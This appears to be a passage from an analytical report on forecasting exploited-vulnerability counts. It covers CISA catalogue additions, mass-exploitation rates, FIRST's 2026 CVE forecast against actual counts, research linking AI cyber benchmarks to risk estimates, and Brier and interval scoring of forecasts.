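KBY Technologies suggests that if CISA's additions dropped sharply but attacks did not, the likely cause would be a change in how CISA works. A forecaster should check Google's and VulnCheck's counts before concluding that attackers had lost interest.

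### Mass-exploitation events

No agency keeps an official list of mass exploitation events. Mass exploitation here means that attackers break into at least 100 organisations through one flaw, or one chain of flaws, within 90 days of the first known attack. The evidence has to come from the software's maker, a government agency or a named security company.

The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 meet this definition, with more than 400 victims. So does the 2026 PaperCut campaign, if the hundreds of organisations it hit were all broken into. PHP2Shell did not meet it in the first weeks, because its largest known case involved 24 firewalls. WP2Shell, a pair of WordPress flaws that attackers chained together in July 2026, is harder to classify. Cisco Talos passed on reports of widespread exploit attempts within about three days of disclosure, but the definition counts only break-ins.

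Two clear cases in two years suggest a rate of one a year. The true rate is probably higher, because a systematic search would likely find more cases and many victims never come forward. Suppose the rate for 2027 is equally likely to be one, two or four events a year. Averaging the forecasts from these three rates gives an 83% chance of at least one event and a 14% chance of five or more, with a median of two.

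A forecaster who used only the average rate of 2.3 events a year would put the chance of no event at 10% and the chance of five or more at 9%. Accounting for uncertainty about the rate raises both probabilities.

These rates do not rise in proportion to disclosures, because mass attacks depend more on which products attackers can reach than on how many flaws exist. The number of victims can also grow without new flaws. Forescout counted 4,544 ransomware attacks in the first half of 2026, up 25% from a year earlier, while the number of new catalogue entries CISA marked as used in ransomware attacks stayed flat for the year.

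### From test scores to risk estimates

The largest uncertainty in the catalogue forecast is how much AI will add to attackers' output, which is estimated by judgement. Several research groups have tried to make such judgements more systematic by linking them to AI test scores.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for bottlenecks, the steps of an attack that require the most time, skill or money. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, and grouped attacks into seven typical chains of steps. They then built 50 test tasks covering different phases of an attack.

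A high score on a task matters most if the task is a bottleneck for attackers. If a gang spends 80% of its effort finding its way through networks and 5% writing exploits, an AI that takes over all the exploit writing saves only 5% of that effort, while one that halves the work inside networks saves 40%. Forecasters can use this to decide which scores to watch, but it doesn't give them a probability of harm.

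SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, asks experts for the probabilities. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a model of cyber risk. The researchers considered the method promising but in need of improvement.

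SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), contains nine risk models for different kinds of attack. Each model breaks the attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each success. Experts gave estimates through a Delphi process, revising them after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The researchers also had language models act as experts. They used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the estimates many thousands of times, to get a range for the total risk.

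An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Without AI, 100 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $20 million. Experts see that a new model has passed a difficult test and estimate that it would raise the number of gangs, the attacks per gang and the success rate by 20% each. The total becomes

120 × 24 × 6% × $200,000 = $34.6 million,

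which is 73% more. If the true increases were only 10% each, the total would rise by 33%. Fairly small errors by the experts would have more than doubled the estimated effect of AI.

One of the main objections to elicited probabilities is that a long chain of guesses produces a precise-looking number. Simulation helps by replacing each guess with a range, but only if it allows for shared errors. Experts who overestimate AI's effect on one step will probably overestimate it on the others too. If the simulation draws each step independently, these errors partly cancel and the final range is too narrow.

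Experts also rarely learn whether such estimates were right, so they have little chance to improve. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who estimates an AI model's effect on ransomware may never find out, because nobody can observe the same year without the model. The best response is to ask the same experts some questions that will resolve within months, such as how many vulnerabilities CISA will add to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog next quarter, and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. Skill at predicting short-term counts may not carry over to predicting long-term harm, but a poor record would be a reason to doubt an expert's estimates.

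Using language models as experts makes it easy to ask thousands of questions, but copies of the same model don't give independent opinions. They learned from the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement between them is only weak evidence of accuracy.

Putting numbers on the risk is useful even when it is this uncertain, though some people may object to using numbers at all. A company that decides how much to spend on security, or a government that decides whether to restrict a model, is already acting on some estimate of the risk, and writing that estimate down lets other people see which step they disagree with. In the catalogue forecast, for example, a critic could accept everything except the 10% for attackers' growing ability, replace it with 40%, and get about 570 entries instead of 450.

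### How FIRST's forecast for 2026 turned out

In February 2026, FIRST predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The same method's forecast for all of 2025 had missed by only 7.48%.

In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 CVEs, about 11% above its February median (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Reports of the revision often repeat that disclosures were running 46% above the forecast. Gamblin's figures show that this percentage compares disclosures from January to April with a monthly forecast that totals only 43,757 for the year.

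| FIRST's forecast for 2026 | CVEs | CVE.ICU's count on 14 November, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| February median | 59,427 | 64% higher |
| June revision | about 66,000 | 48% higher |
| Upper end of February's 90% interval | 117,673 | 17% lower |

Both central forecasts were already far too low with six weeks of the year left. The June revision used data up to the end of April, but it was still far off because its model assumed that the existing publication pattern would continue. It projected 5,499 CVEs for August, but Google counted 10,740.

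The February interval did better, but it will probably fail too. The count would pass the interval's upper end of 117,673 if CVEs kept coming out at more than about 420 a day, and the autumn pace was about 600. Both ends of the interval lie a factor of 1.98 from the median, which suggests FIRST's model was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If the distribution was lognormal, FIRST gave about a 10% chance of a total above 100,000 and about a 3.5% chance of 126,000 or more.

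In February, FIRST forecast a median of 51,018 CVEs for 2027. At 600 a day, that year's total would reach the forecast before the end of March.

The June update also included a separate forecast, called an overlay, for flaws that need urgent attention. A flaw counted as urgent if it was in CISA's catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%. APNIC summarised the result as "largely flat". Gamblin's detailed projection for May to December covered only the CVEs that GitHub and VulnCheck assign. He expected 47 of GitHub's 7,773 CVEs and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 to be urgent. The CVEs these two organisations assign are mostly the newly numbered flaws that attackers have least reason to use, so the projection is of little use for predicting urgent flaws in Microsoft or Cisco products.

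CISA's additions were 16% above the previous year's in January to April 2026, 11% above by the end of June, and 45% above by 27 November. FIRST was right that urgent flaws would grow much more slowly than CVEs, but its forecast of "flat" was wrong by the autumn. The part of the overlay based on EPSS is harder to check because a new version of EPSS changed the scores in June, which alone could have changed the number of flaws scoring above 10%.

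### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which Jacobs and colleagues reported for EPSS, also works for a single yes-or-no question. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and states 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% instead would give 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

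For a count, an interval score rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a 90% interval,

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 20 for a 90% interval and 10 for an 80% interval. Again, a lower score is better.

FIRST's interval was 87,661 CVEs wide. If 2026 ends at 115,000, inside the interval, the score is 87,661. If it ends at 126,000, the miss of 8,327 adds 166,540, for a score of about 254,000. A narrower forecast of 50,000 to 80,000 would score only 30,000 in an ordinary year, but 950,000 if the total reached 126,000. FIRST's wide interval looked unhelpful in February, but at that total it would score far better than the narrow one.

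The same rule applies to the forecast for CISA's catalogue. If the total were 600, the range of 290 to 700 would score its width, 410, while a narrower 80% range of 350 to 550 would score 200 + 10 × 50 = 700. If the total were 450, the narrower range would score better, with 200 against 410.

### Three questions that would test the rival views

A question can separate rival views only if they give it different probabilities. The following three would do so:

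- Will CISA add more than 550 flaws to its catalogue in 2027, according to the file on its website on 15 January 2028?
- Will VulnCheck's list on 31 March 2027 show at least 350 CVEs from the second half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication?
- Will CISA have marked at least 40 of its 2027 additions as used in ransomware attacks by 15 January 2028?

The second question needs a higher threshold for a surge than the old projection of 96,000 CVEs suggested. If 2026 ends at 125,000, about 90,000 of those would come out in the second half. The number of flaws exploited early would stay near 200 if it does not rise with disclosures, reach about 285 if it grows 30% with each doubling of disclosures, and reach about 510 if it grows in proportion to them.

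The 28 flaws marked as used in ransomware by 27 November 2026 suggest about 31 for the full year. The 2027 figure would also be about 31 if ransomware gangs do not respond to disclosures. It would rise to about 47 if the number of flaws they use grows in proportion to the total number of CVEs and that total reaches 190,000.

The probabilities below are rough because they allow for new sensors, changes at CISA and chance. The last column weights the slow-growth model at 60% and each of the other models at 20%.

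| Question | No response | Slow growth (30% per doubling) | Growth in proportion | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 550 CISA additions | 10% | 27% | 55% | 29% |
| At least 350 early cases on VulnCheck's list | 5% | 25% | 85% | 33% |
| At least 40 additions marked for ransomware | 5% | 20% | 65% | 26% |

Someone convinced by the flat ransomware figures of 2026 could reasonably go below 26% on the last question.

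Suppose the second question resolves yes and the other two resolve no. The combined forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.20. A sceptic who gave each event 5% would score 0.30, and someone who gave each 50% would score 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show who forecasts best, particularly because one surge in attacks could affect all three answers.

The second question resolves first, so its answer can improve the forecast for the rest of 2027. If the answer is yes, each model's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave to yes. The weight on proportional growth rises from 20% to 52%, while the weights on slow growth and no response fall to 45% and 3%. The chance of more than 550 CISA additions rises from 29% to 41%. If the answer is no, the weight on proportional growth falls to about 4.5%, and the chance of more than 550 additions falls to about 23%.
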